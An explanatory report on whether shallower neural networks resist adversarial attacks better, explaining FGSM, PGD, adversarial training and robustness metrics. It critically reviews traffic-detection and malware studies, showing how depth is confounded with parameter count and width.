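# Does a shallower neural network resist adversarial attacks better? The evidence on depth and what confounds it

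## What is being asked, and how is robustness measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Most research deals with neural networks that classify photographs, where the change to each pixel is too small for a person comparing the two pictures to notice. These networks compute in layers, each working on the output of the one before. Between 2012 and 2015, the leading image classifiers grew from 8 layers to 152 and became far more accurate. The question is whether added layers also make a network easier to attack. Some researchers think they do, at least for some kinds of data. For detectors of malicious network traffic, elShehaby and Matrawy's *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reported that extra layers weakened resistance. Their follow-up, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based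 Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), recommends shallow models in place of any explicit defence.

The answer matters because adversarial training, the defence that is known to work, requires much more computation than ordinary training and lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. It trains the network on inputs that an attack has just altered. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster methods, lists 11 forward and 11 backward passes through the network per batch of data for the common ten-step form, compared with one of each for ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with undefended ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, the trained models' accuracy on unaltered images was on average 7.6 percentage points lower than that of undefended networks of the same or a closely related design. If removing layers worked as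 well, it would provide robustness without these drawbacks, and the smaller network would also train and run faster.

### Depth, width and size

In a fully connected network, every unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer. Suppose such a network has seven inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and two outputs. Its depth is three, the number of layers with learned weights that an input passes through. Many papers count only the hidden layers, which gives two here. Its width is four, the number of units in each hidden layer. The first layer has 7 × 4 weights and 4 biases, for a total of 32 learned numbers, or parameters. The second layer has 20 and the third has 10, so the network has 62 parameters. Processing one input takes 28 + 16 + 8 = 52 multiplications, each followed by an addition. It is usual for image networks to count each such pair as one operation, which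 gives 52 FLOPs.

Adding a third hidden layer of four units raises the depth to four, but also raises the parameter count to 82 and the FLOPs to 68. Replacing the original network's two hidden layers with a single layer of six units reduces the depth to two and keeps the parameter count at 62, but makes the network 1.5 times as wide, with 54 FLOPs. Changing the depth of such a network always changes something else too. A confound is anything that changes along with depth and could itself produce a difference in robustness.

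Image classifiers are mostly convolutional: their layers slide small filters across the picture, and width means the number of filters, or channels, in a layer. Simply stacking such layers stops working at some point. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that a plain 34-layer network made slightly more errors than a plain 18-layer one on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with a thousand classes. Their remedy was the residual block, a pair or triple of layers whose output is added to its own input:

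y = F(x) + x

The skip connection that carries x forward has no parameters. With it, the 34-layer network beat the 18-layer one by almost three percentage points. More depth also doesn't have to mean more computation. The 34-layer network uses 3.6 billion FLOPs per image, 18% of what the older 19-layer VGG network uses.

Designers arrange residual blocks in stages, groups of consecutive blocks that work at the same image resolution. From one stage to the next, the resolution usually halves and the number of channels doubles, so a block has about four times as many parameters as one in the previous stage. Robustness research most often uses the wide residual networks from *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016). In the paper's notation, WRN-34-10 has 34 convolutional layers and ten times the channels of the original thin design. It has three stages of five blocks, with two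 layers per block, plus four more layers. The parameter count grows in proportion to the number of blocks but with the square of the width, so WRN-40-8 and WRN-28-10 are nearly the same size, at 35.7 and 36.5 million parameters, even though WRN-40-8 has twelve more layers.

### What the attacker does

Write x for the input, y for its correct label, θ for the network's parameters and L for the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that solves

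maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ε is the perturbation budget. The most common norm is ℓ∞, the largest change to any single pixel value, so the allowed inputs form a small box around x, which the literature calls the ε-ball. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the public leaderboard from which Bunzel took the models, fixed the budgets that most image studies now use: 8/255 of the pixel range for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

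The cheapest attack takes one step. The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign of the gradient ∇ₓL at each pixel shows whether raising that pixel's value would raise the loss. FGSM uses only this sign and moves every pixel by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. The reasoning behind it comes from linear models. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of n inputs and the weights have average magnitude m, then moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at ε = 8/255, weights with an average magnitude of 0.01 are enough to move the score by almost 1, though no single pixel has changed visibly.

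That argument does not rely on depth, and experiments in the same paper support this. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM at ε = 0.25 drove a softmax classifier with a single layer of weights to 99.9% error, while a network with hidden layers reached 89.4%. Goodfellow and his co-authors called the criticism of deep networks as especially vulnerable "somewhat misguided" because a network with hidden units, unlike a linear one, can at least represent a function that stays constant around each training point. So adversarial examples do not require depth. But this comparison of two quite different models does not show whether a network with ten hidden layers is more vulnerable than one with five.

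FGSM is exact for a linear model and a rough guess for anything else, because the gradient at x may be a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the ball. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

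Here α is the step size, and Π moves any point outside the ε-ball to the nearest point in it. The attack usually starts at a random point in the ball and typically takes twenty steps of size ε/10.

PGD still depends on a well-chosen step size and a usable gradient. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the inputs that survived the previous ones. Two are self-adjusting versions of PGD with different losses, one looks for the smallest sufficient perturbation, and one uses no gradients. A failed attack still doesn't prove that the network is robust on an input, because it may have missed an adversarial example, for instance through gradient masking, where gradients mislead or stall the search. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound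 on true robust accuracy. A lower bound requires certified robustness, a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction.

### Two ways of training

Standard training picks the parameters that make the average loss on unaltered data small:

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Adversarial training puts the attacker's problem inside the same objective, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it:

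minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In practice the inner maximum cannot be computed exactly, so for each batch the training program runs PGD with the current parameters, then updates the parameters on the altered batch.

Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained an MNIST network on an even mix of clean and FGSM-altered digits, which cut its error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. The test was lenient because it used the same one-step attack as the training. Still, the error fell by more than seventy points without a change in the kind of model, which suggests that training can affect robustness a great deal and that any effect of depth has to be detectable alongside effects of that size.

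### Accuracy under attack and attack success rate

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under attack, with every input it had wrong from the start counting as a failure. The attack success rate, ASR, usually covers only the inputs that the classifier first got right, and gives the share of those that the attack turns into errors. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, state how the three fit together:

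robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR)

The robustness ranking of two classifiers with different clean accuracies can therefore depend on the measure. In a hypothetical example, classifiers A, B and C are tested on 1,000 images split equally among ten classes. C gives every image the same label.

| Classifier | Right before attack | Turned by the attack | Right under attack | Robust accuracy | ASR |
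|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 380 | 570 | 57% | 40% |
| B | 800 | 280 | 520 | 52% | 35% |
| C | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10% | 0% |

B is safer than A when measured by ASR, and C gets a perfect score despite being useless, but A has the highest robust accuracy. If A were the deeper network, as the more accurate one often is, one study could correctly report from these figures that depth worsens ASR, and another that it improves robust accuracy, so they would seem to disagree about whether depth helps.

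Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, prefer ASR for this kind of comparison because robust accuracy mixes a model's resistance with its accuracy on unattacked images. That is a fair point, but ASR has a selection problem. The 150 extra images that A gets right are probably harder, with thin margins that make attacks on them likely to succeed, and they count toward A's ASR but not B's. Robust accuracy is the better measure of how many answers will be right under attack. To compare resistance alone, one can attack only images that every model classifies correctly, as Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) did in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* to check their main results (327 of their 1,000 images, for 18 models).

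Definitions also vary between papers. The formula in *RobustBlack* counts any change of prediction, even if the original prediction was wrong. *RDI* (2025), which proposes a new robustness score, sets adversarial accuracy equal to 1 − ASR. Under the usual definition of ASR, this is true only if clean accuracy is 100%. Using it here would give A an adversarial accuracy of 60% and B 65%, reversing their order.

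When an attack succeeds on nearly every image, the attack success rate (ASR) no longer shows which models are more robust. Su and colleagues had this problem with their strongest attacks, so they compared the size of the smallest perturbation that fools each model instead. The larger this perturbation is, the more robust the model.

### Three claims in one sentence

"Deeper networks are easier to attack" can mean at least three things. One is a causal claim that increasing depth, with all else equal, raises the attack success rate (ASR). But as the small network above shows, parameter count and width cannot both stay fixed when depth changes. Anyone testing this claim therefore has to report which of them they held fixed, and has to train and attack the networks in the same way.

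It can also be an observation about models as people have actually built them. The 18 ImageNet classifiers of Su and colleagues are a sample of that kind, and depth hardly goes with size among them: the 16-layer VGG network has 138 million parameters and the 22-layer Inception-v1 has 6.7 million. Their clean accuracies run from 41.5% to 82.7%. A correlation between depth and ASR in such a collection could be real and still owe nothing to depth. An early version of the RobustBench leaderboard makes the point with only three entries. Two 70-layer networks led on CIFAR-10 with robust accuracies of 66.6% and 65.9%, and a 106-layer network of the same family and width came third with 64.6%. Deeper looks worse, until one reads the column for extra training data: both 70-layer networks had used it and the 106-layer one had not. (By the time of Bunzel's comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 model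 was a 94-layer network, with 75.28%. That is no evidence for depth either, for the same reason.)

The remaining claim is that removing some layers from a particular model will lower its ASR. Of the three claims, this is the closest to what a practitioner wants to know, and it depends heavily on what happens to the model after the removal. *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes an experiment that removed single filters or layers from a trained network without adjusting it further. Fewer than 10% of the filters could be removed with a gain in robustness and no loss of ordinary performance. In *Effective Layer Pruning Through Similarity Metric Perspective* (2024), pruning layers from a 56-layer residual network improved its resistance to FGSM at every level of pruning, though FGSM is a weak test. Both experiments started from a network trained with all its layers,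 so neither shows how robust a network designed to be shallow would be.

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained each shortened variant of WRN-34-10. Robust accuracy rose when they removed blocks from the last stage and fell when they removed blocks from either of the first two.

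## Which experiments say that shallow networks are safer?

The most direct claim that shallow networks are safer comes from two studies of network intrusion detection by elShehaby and Matrawy. In the detectors they study, software condenses each flow, meaning the packets exchanged over one connection, into a list of numbers such as its duration, largest packet size and average gap between packets. A neural network then uses these features, not the contents of the traffic, to classify the flow as benign or malicious. The attacker wants malicious flows to pass as benign.

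### Five networks on traffic data

In the first study, dated October 2025, elShehaby and Matrawy trained five fully connected networks on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public collection of traffic from simulated company networks. After cleaning, each traffic flow had 78 features. The shallowest network has one hidden layer of 64 units. The others have hidden layers of 64-128, 64-128-128, 64-128-512-128 and 64-128-512-128-64 units. They attacked all five with FGSM at budgets up to ε = 0.1. They had rescaled the numerical features to unit variance, so the largest budget is a tenth of a standard deviation. The parameter counts in the table follow from the layer widths.

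| Hidden layers | Parameters | Recall, ε = 0.04 | Recall, ε = 0.06 | Recall, ε = 0.08 | Recall, ε = 0.1 | Accuracy, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,121 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.933 | 0.700 | 0.939 |
| 2 | 13,505 | 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.885 | 0.533 | 0.906 |
| 3 | 30,017 | 0.999 | 0.956 | 0.431 | 0.285 | 0.857 |
| 4 | 145,217 | 0.999 | 0.954 | 0.539 | 0.325 | 0.865 |
| 5 | 153,409 | 0.915 | 0.592 | 0.246 | 0.000 | 0.800 |

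Recall is the share of malicious flows that the network detects. Without an attack, it is at least 0.999 for all five networks, so the extra layers brought no benefit on clean traffic. At ε = 0.04, recall has fallen only for the deepest network. By ε = 0.1, the one-layer network still detects 70% of malicious flows, while the five-layer network detects none.

Accuracy hides most of this because four fifths of the test flows are benign. At ε = 0.1, the five-layer network labels every flow benign and still has an accuracy of 0.800. Between the shallowest and the deepest network, accuracy differs by 14 points and recall by 70. The paper also reports precision, the share of alarms that are justified, which implies that false alarms became rarer under attack in every network. That is odd, because FGSM should push benign flows towards the malicious side. The paper does not comment on this.

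The trend is unlikely to be pure chance. If depth and everything that varies with it made no difference, all 120 possible orders would be equally likely, and only 5 of them are this close to perfect (at most one swap of neighbours away). But there is only one network per depth, and the paper does not report training epochs, optimiser, learning rate or random seeds. The results therefore don't show how much a network's recall would change if someone trained it again.

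The parameter count also rises thirtyfold from the first network to the last, so size could explain the overall result just as well as depth. But size doesn't explain the individual steps well. Going from three hidden layers to four multiplies the parameters by almost five, yet recall at ε = 0.1 rises slightly, from 0.285 to 0.325. Going from four to five adds less than 6% to the parameters, and recall drops to zero. Depth doesn't explain the first of these steps well either, since a fourth layer should have lowered recall. Width may have played a part (the four-layer network is the first with a 512-unit layer), and so may luck in training. Separating these explanations would require networks of different depth and equal size, each trained several times.

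### The same designs on handwritten digits

elShehaby and Matrawy repeated the experiment on MNIST, where each input has 784 pixels and there are ten classes. They conclude that depth has only a modest effect on images and that robustness depends mainly on ε. Their figures contain more than that. At ε = 0.04, accuracy falls a little with depth, from 0.764 for one hidden layer to 0.734 for five. At ε = 0.1 the order is nearly the opposite: 0.353, 0.425, 0.479, 0.501 and 0.451 from one to five hidden layers. The shallowest network is now the worst of the five, almost 15 points behind the four-layer one.

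The reversal remains after accounting for differences in clean accuracy. By the formula that links clean accuracy, robust accuracy and ASR, the attack at ε = 0.04 succeeds on about 13% of the digits that the one-layer network originally classified correctly, compared with 18% for the five-layer network. At ε = 0.1, it succeeds on 60% and 50%, respectively. Whether depth appears to hurt or help therefore depends on which attack budget is tested.

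These networks also classify digits poorly, with clean accuracy between 87.4% and 90.7%. Fully connected networks of this size normally reach at least 97% on MNIST, and even a linear classifier reaches about 90%. Training probably stopped too early or went wrong in some other way, so the results may not carry over to properly trained networks.

The MNIST experiment is only loosely comparable to the traffic experiment because its networks differ less in size. With 784 inputs, the first layer is much larger, and the five networks have between 50,890 and 199,178 parameters. The deepest is about four times the size of the shallowest, compared with thirty times on the traffic data. If size rather than depth caused the drop in recall, this narrower range alone should make the effect weaker on MNIST.

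### About 2,200 configurations

The second study, from May 2026, is much larger. In it, elShehaby and Matrawy kept the same five arrangements of hidden layers and used a corrected version of the same dataset. They varied the number of features (12, 30, 50, 75, 100 or 123), the activation function (ReLU, ELU or Tanh) and the dropout rate (0 or 50%). The activation function is the nonlinear function each unit applies to its summed input, and dropout randomly switches off units during training. The researchers attacked the networks with FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start, at budgets up to ε = 0.5.

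They count about 2,200 configurations, but the factors they list combine to 5 × 6 × 3 × 2 = 180 networks, so most of the configurations are presumably the same networks under different attacks and budgets. The 95% confidence intervals in their plots describe the spread across these settings, not how much the result would vary between repeated training runs of the same network.

Averaged over all settings, ASR rises steadily from one hidden layer to five. It also rises for each of the three attacks and at each budget. Clean accuracy is above 0.995 everywhere, so the ASR comparison avoids the usual problem of models differing in accuracy. The second study therefore makes it unlikely that the first result was specific to FGSM or to one unusually vulnerable five-layer network. However, it does not separate depth from size. The authors describe their earlier experiment as having isolated depth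 as a single variable, but the deeper networks in both studies are also far larger.

The other factors matter at least as much to the recommendation. ASR was lower at every depth with ReLU, the most common activation function, than with the other two, and it rose much less as layers were added. Dropout made little difference. ASR generally increased with the number of features, except at the bottom of the range, where networks with 12 features were easier to attack than networks with 30 at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. The paper's explanation is that all 12 features are important, so any perturbation disturbs something the network relies on.

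The case for replacing adversarial training with a shallow network rests on one comparison between an undefended ReLU network with a single hidden layer and 30 features, and adversarially trained networks with four and five hidden layers and all 123 features. At ε = 0.5, the attack success rate (ASR) stays below 0.3 for the shallow network. It exceeds 0.5 and 0.6 for the deep networks with ReLU, and comes close to 1 for those with ELU or Tanh.

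That is a large gap, but depth, feature count and training all differ between the two sides. At equal ε, someone attacking a 123-feature network can move four times as many numbers as someone attacking a 30-feature network, which by itself makes the attack stronger. Several comparisons are missing that would have been easy to run:

- a five-layer network with the same 30 features and no defence
- a one-layer network with all 123 features
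- a one-layer network with 30 features and adversarial training, which might have beaten everything in the study

The paper also does not state which attack and budget were used for the adversarial training. Half a standard deviation on every feature is a big change, and if the training budget was much smaller, the deep networks were tested well outside the range they were trained on. Some of the shallow network's low ASR may also reflect a weak attack, since the paper attributes ReLU's advantage to gradient masking.

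One result in the 2026 study is hard to reconcile with the others. The attacks greatly reduced the one-layer network's confidence but barely reduced the five-layer network's. Since the deep networks also had a high ASR, elShehaby and Matrawy conclude that deep networks make highly confident errors. But they define the confidence drop as the decrease in the network's probability for the correct class, so a confident error requires a large drop. Suppose a network gives a malicious flow a probability of 0.99 of being malicious. To change the label, the attack has to lower this probability below 0.5, a drop of more than 0.49. To make the network 95% sure that the flow is benign, the attack has to lower it to 0.05, a drop of 0.94.

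A small drop in the probability of the correct class can change the label only if the network barely favored that class before the attack, and it will then barely favor the wrong one afterward. Perhaps the plots instead show the probability of whichever class the network predicts, which can stay near 1 while the label changes. The paper's interpretation would then be right, but its definition of the plotted value would be wrong. If the definition is right, the small drops suggest that the attacks did little to the deep networks, which contradicts the ASR figures.

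### Few inputs and complicated boundaries

elShehaby and Matrawy explain the difference between traffic and images by the number of inputs. An image has so many pixels, they argue, that even a shallow network is easy to attack and extra layers change little. Traffic data has few features, which protects a shallow network. Extra layers then make the decision boundary more convoluted and offer gradient-based attacks more ways across it.

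Neither study measured the shape of a decision boundary, so this part is conjecture. The comparison with MNIST cannot establish the role of input dimension either, because the two experiments also differ in the number of classes, clean accuracy, how fast the networks grow and what a given ε means. The 2026 study's data could provide a better test. If depth matters because the inputs are few, its effect should shrink as the number of features grows from 12 to 123. However, the study reports only that ASR generally rises with depth at almost every feature count.

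For the link between complexity and vulnerability, the 2025 paper cites Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*. They measured the complexity of image classifiers by their effective dimensionality:

N = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + z)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, and z is a positive constant. An eigenvalue much larger than z adds almost 1 to the sum and a much smaller one adds almost 0, so N is roughly the number of independent directions in parameter space along which the loss curves sharply. Models with a lower N were generally more robust to PGD and AutoAttack, and elShehaby and Matrawy rely on this finding.

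Their argument also assumes that deeper networks have a higher N, but the source reports evidence against this. Within most families of models, Khachaturov and Mullins found that N fell as parameter count rose and that larger models tended to be more robust. In several of these families, the models differ in width. But the residual networks tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers, followed the same trend, with N falling as depth increased. Two other families that vary in depth, the VGG networks on the CIFAR datasets and the residual networks on ImageNet, showed no clear trend. The paper does not support the idea that adding layers increases the kind of complexity that predicts vulnerability.

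### From feature vectors to real traffic

In both studies the attack alters the feature vector directly. Real attackers can only alter packets, and they have to accept whatever features result. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "side-effect features" for features that change only because the altered object has to remain valid. For example, an attacker who pads one packet to raise the largest-packet feature also raises the total bytes and the average packet size, whether or not that helps the attack.

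elShehaby and Matrawy know these limits well. In *A Novel Perturb-ability Score* (2024) they rated the 88 features of the corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018 data by how freely an attacker could change them. They put 38 in the lowest class, 19 in the middle and 31 in the highest. Changing the destination address or port sends the flow somewhere else. The features of the return traffic depend mostly on the server. Other features are tied together, so that an attacker cannot lengthen a flow while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions.

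FGSM doesn't account for any of this, since it moves every feature by the full ε. The 123 inputs of the 2026 study include yes-or-no codes for the destination's region, and the study describes no rule that would keep the attack from setting one of these codes to 0.5.

The 2025 paper argues that tests on feature vectors cover real attacks because every change to the packets ends up as a change to the features. This argument would work for a network that withstood every perturbation in the ε-ball, although real changes to traffic can be larger than ε. It does not work for comparing two networks that both fail on some perturbations. A deep network may have more adversarial examples in the ε-ball than a shallow one, but real traffic may be able to reach fewer of the deep network's examples than of the shallow network's.

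In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) attacked networks on five tabular tasks, including the detection of botnet traffic with 756 features and 360 constraints on their values. For networks with standard training, robustness to attacks that ignored the constraints had no relation to robustness to attacks that obeyed them. On the botnet data, five architectures had clean accuracies between 95.1% and 97.8%, but their robust accuracies under constrained attack ranged from 0% to 95.3%. These architectures differ in kind, so the figures are not evidence about depth, but the results suggest that a ranking based on unconstrained FGSM or PGD is a poor guide to which intrusion detector is safer in use.

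*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023, revised March 2026) calls attacks on the feature vector "highly impractical" because outsiders cannot see the features, do not know which ones the detector uses, and cannot query it to find out. The May 2026 study, by the same researchers, repeats this point and uses it to argue for shallow networks. It argues that if a shallow network withstands an attacker with full knowledge, it should withstand a real one better, and that a resource-intensive defence against unlikely attacks is not worthwhile.

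The point about value is reasonable, but it is an argument against adversarial training in this field, and it applies to deep networks as well. The shallow network's only remaining advantage is its training time. With 30 features, a network with one hidden layer took 8 seconds to train and one with five took 31 seconds.

### Other security data

No independent group appears to have repeated either study or published a reply. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) compares a convolutional network, a recurrent network and a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on intrusion detection. Under PGD at ε = 0.01, the recurrent network was 68.6% accurate and the random forest only 26.9%, so replacing a neural network with an older, simpler kind of model gave no protection there. However, the paper compares types of model and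 does not vary depth.

Two older studies of malware detectors did vary depth. Their inputs are lists of features, which resemble traffic data more than photographs do. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) trained networks with one to four hidden layers of 10 to 300 units to recognise malicious Android apps. Their attack could only add entries to an app's manifest file, so that the app would keep working. This makes it more realistic than FGSM on a feature vector. Depending on the network, roughly 50% to 85% of the malicious apps evaded detection, and resistance did not consistently follow from architecture. Grosse and colleagues also tried reducing the number of features, which did not protect the networks and sometimes made the attack easier. That result is a reason for caution about the feature reduction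 in elShehaby and Matrawy's recipe.

Stokes, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models*, found the opposite of the traffic result. Adding hidden layers barely improved malware detection but made the networks significantly harder to fool, and resistance kept increasing with the number of layers. The study used more than 2.3 million Windows files, described by yes-or-no features of how each program behaved when an antivirus engine emulated it. The attacker knew the whole model and switched features on or off one at a time, choosing those with the most influence on the output.

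This experiment shares some of the weaknesses of the traffic studies. Stokes and colleagues did not alter any actual malware. They assumed that its author could remove an incriminating feature and do the same damage another way. All their hidden layers have 2,000 units, so width stays constant, unlike in the traffic experiments. But each extra layer adds about four million parameters, and size could explain the benefit they found just as well as the harm that elShehaby and Matrawy found.

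## What must be held fixed to isolate depth?

In both the malware and traffic experiments, the deeper networks were usually also larger. This is hard to avoid because inserting a hidden layer of w units between fully connected layers of the same width adds w² + w parameters and w² multiplications per input. At a width of 64, that is 4,160 parameters per layer. To keep the total number of parameters constant, the experimenter normally has to make every layer narrower, so the meaning of a result depends on what the experimenter held fixed.

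### Ways to match networks

| Held fixed | What changes with depth | What a difference in robustness shows |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Parameters and FLOPs rise | The total effect of adding layers |
| Parameter count | Layers get narrower | The effect of arranging the same number of weights more deeply |
| FLOPs | Layers get narrower, and parameter count may change | How best to spend a computing budget |
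| Width and parameter count, by reusing weights | FLOPs rise | The effect of more processing steps with the same weights |

Holding width fixed suits someone deciding whether to add a layer to a working detector, since the extra parameters come with the layer. But it cannot separate the effect of depth from the effect of added size.

Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, call this problem the "confound between depth and size". They built families of language models with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. Within each family, they added layers and narrowed the feed-forward part of each layer to keep the total number of parameters constant. The models that predicted text best in the three families had 5, 12 and 24 layers. Performance began to worsen once the feed-forward part was narrower than the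 vectors it received, so the results for the deepest models reflect the damage from narrow layers as much as the effect of depth.

In a fully connected network, matching parameters nearly matches FLOPs too, because each weight is used in one multiplication per input. In a convolutional network it may not, because each filter is applied at every position in the image. In WRN-28-10 on 32×32 images, an extra block adds about 0.46 million parameters in the first stage and 7.4 million in the last. Either block adds 0.47 billion FLOPs, because the last stage has one-sixteenth as many positions. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) lists two 34-layer networks with 66.5 and 68.1 million parameters that need 9.6 and 19.1 billion FLOPs. Networks of equal size can also differ in how their blocks are divided among stages. Among the networks of about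 20 million parameters that Huang, Wang and colleagues trained, changing only that division changed robust accuracy by about six points.

Some wide residual networks of different depths have nearly the same parameter count and compute. WRN-28-20 and WRN-46-15 have about 146 and 147 million parameters, and each uses about 21 billion FLOPs. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) compared them after adversarial training. The 46-layer network's robust accuracy was 0.96 points higher, or 0.66 points higher when both had extra training data.

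The experimental design can change the answer even within one paper. Huang, Lu and colleagues adversarially trained 343 residual networks that differed only in how many blocks each stage had, and found no substantial correlation between depth and robustness. When they held FLOPs fixed and reduced the number of channels to add blocks, robustness rose with depth up to a point and then fell rapidly. The results are compatible because the first experiment measured the effect of adding blocks, while the second measured the combined effect of adding blocks and reducing width.

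A full grid, with every combination of several depths and widths, lets the experimenter make all of these comparisons from one set of networks. It takes a lot of compute, so grids tend to have only one training run per combination. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, trained 30 language models this way. At a width of 512, the loss fell from 3.945 with 2 layers to 3.435 with 16, but was 3.468 with 24 layers and 3.441 with 32. They used the same random seed throughout and conclude that the remaining differences come purely from architecture. That doesn't follow, because the same seed produces different starting weights in networks of different shapes, so the gap of 0.033 between 16 and 24 layers could be luck.

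Their matched pair at about 7 billion parameters has a larger gap, with a loss of 2.298 for 32 layers and 2.417 for 64. But the paper gives two sets of parameter counts for this pair. The deeper model is 0.48 billion parameters smaller in one set and 0.16 billion larger in the other.

Reusing weights is the one way to add layers while keeping both width and parameter count constant. Eigen, Rolfe and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding Deep Architectures using a Recursive Convolutional Network*, built convolutional networks in which every layer after the first applied the same filters. Eight such layers have as many parameters as one, though they take more computation. On CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, adding layers generally lowered the error on clean images, so the extra processing steps helped by themselves. (On CIFAR-10, test error rose slightly at eight layers while training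 error kept falling, which is overfitting.)

Eigen and colleagues also compared pairs of networks with equal depth and nearly equal parameter counts but different widths, for example 71 and 108 channels. The networks in each pair had about the same clean accuracy. If robustness behaved the same way, narrowing the layers to keep the parameter count constant would do little harm. They did not test robustness, and they caution that networks with shared weights are less well understood than ordinary ones.

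### Confounds and mediators

This report has so far used "confound" broadly, but deciding what to adjust for requires distinguishing confounders from mediators. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) explains the distinction for statistics in general. A confounder in the strict sense is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, and one should adjust for it. A mediator is a variable through which the treatment partly affects the outcome, so adjusting for it removes part of the effect being measured.

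The year someone built an image classifier is a confounder, because later models tend to be deeper and their builders also had better training methods. Parameter count at fixed width is a mediator, because adding layers adds parameters. A fixed-width experiment therefore measures the effect of adding layers, while holding parameter count constant measures the effect of arranging the same number of weights in more layers. Both are reasonable ways to study depth, and the two effects can differ in sign.

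An increase in parameter count can be partly a consequence of depth and partly a confound. When elShehaby and Matrawy went from three hidden layers to four, the network gained 115,200 parameters. A new layer with 128 units, as wide as its neighbours, would have added 16,512. The other 98,688 came from making the new layer 512 units wide, which greater depth did not require. Those extra parameters are a confound even for someone who only wants to measure the total effect of adding layers.

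Clean accuracy is another possible mediator, since a deeper network may be more robust simply because it classifies better. Petty and colleagues had a similar problem because their deeper models were better both at handling new combinations of familiar words and at predicting text in general. To separate the two, they compared the fully trained shallowest model with earlier saved versions of the deeper models that predicted text equally well. The deeper models still handled new combinations better. One could compare classifiers at equal clean accuracy in the same way, but the deeper ones would have had less training, which might also affect their robustness.

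### A worked example with four networks

The traffic detectors are small enough to work this out by hand. With 78 inputs, one output and a single hidden layer of h units, a network has 79h parameters going into the hidden layer and h + 1 going into the output, so 80h + 1 in total. With five hidden layers of w units each, the count is

79w + 4(w² + w) + (w + 1) = 4w² + 84w + 1

These formulas give two pairs of nearly equal size:

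| | One hidden layer | Five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 64 units: 5,121 parameters | 27 units each: 5,185 parameters |
| Large | 1,918 units: 153,441 parameters | 186 units each: 154,009 parameters |

The two sizes are close to those of the shallowest and deepest networks in the 2025 traffic study. The networks in each row also need almost the same number of multiplications, 5,056 and 5,049 in the small pair. Fixing only the width would not match the networks this way, because five hidden layers of 64 units have 21,761 parameters, more than four times as many as one layer of 64.

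Comparing the networks in a row shows the effect of depth at a given size, and comparing those in a column shows the effect of size at a given depth. The published comparison runs roughly along the diagonal, from the small one-layer network to the large five-layer one. Suppose that the attack success rate (ASR) is 30% at one end of this diagonal and 60% at the other. All of the following invented results would fit:

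| 1×64 | 5×27 | 1×1,918 | 5×186 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 30% | 60% | Depth does the harm and size is irrelevant |
| 30% | 30% | 60% | 60% | Size does the harm and depth is irrelevant |
| 30% | 45% | 45% | 60% | Depth and size each add 15 points |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 60% | Only a network that is both deep and large is worse |
| 30% | 20% | 70% | 60% | Size does harm and depth protects |

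If the results were those in the bottom row, the five-layer network would be safer at either size. But someone who tested only the two networks on the diagonal would conclude that depth doubles the ASR.

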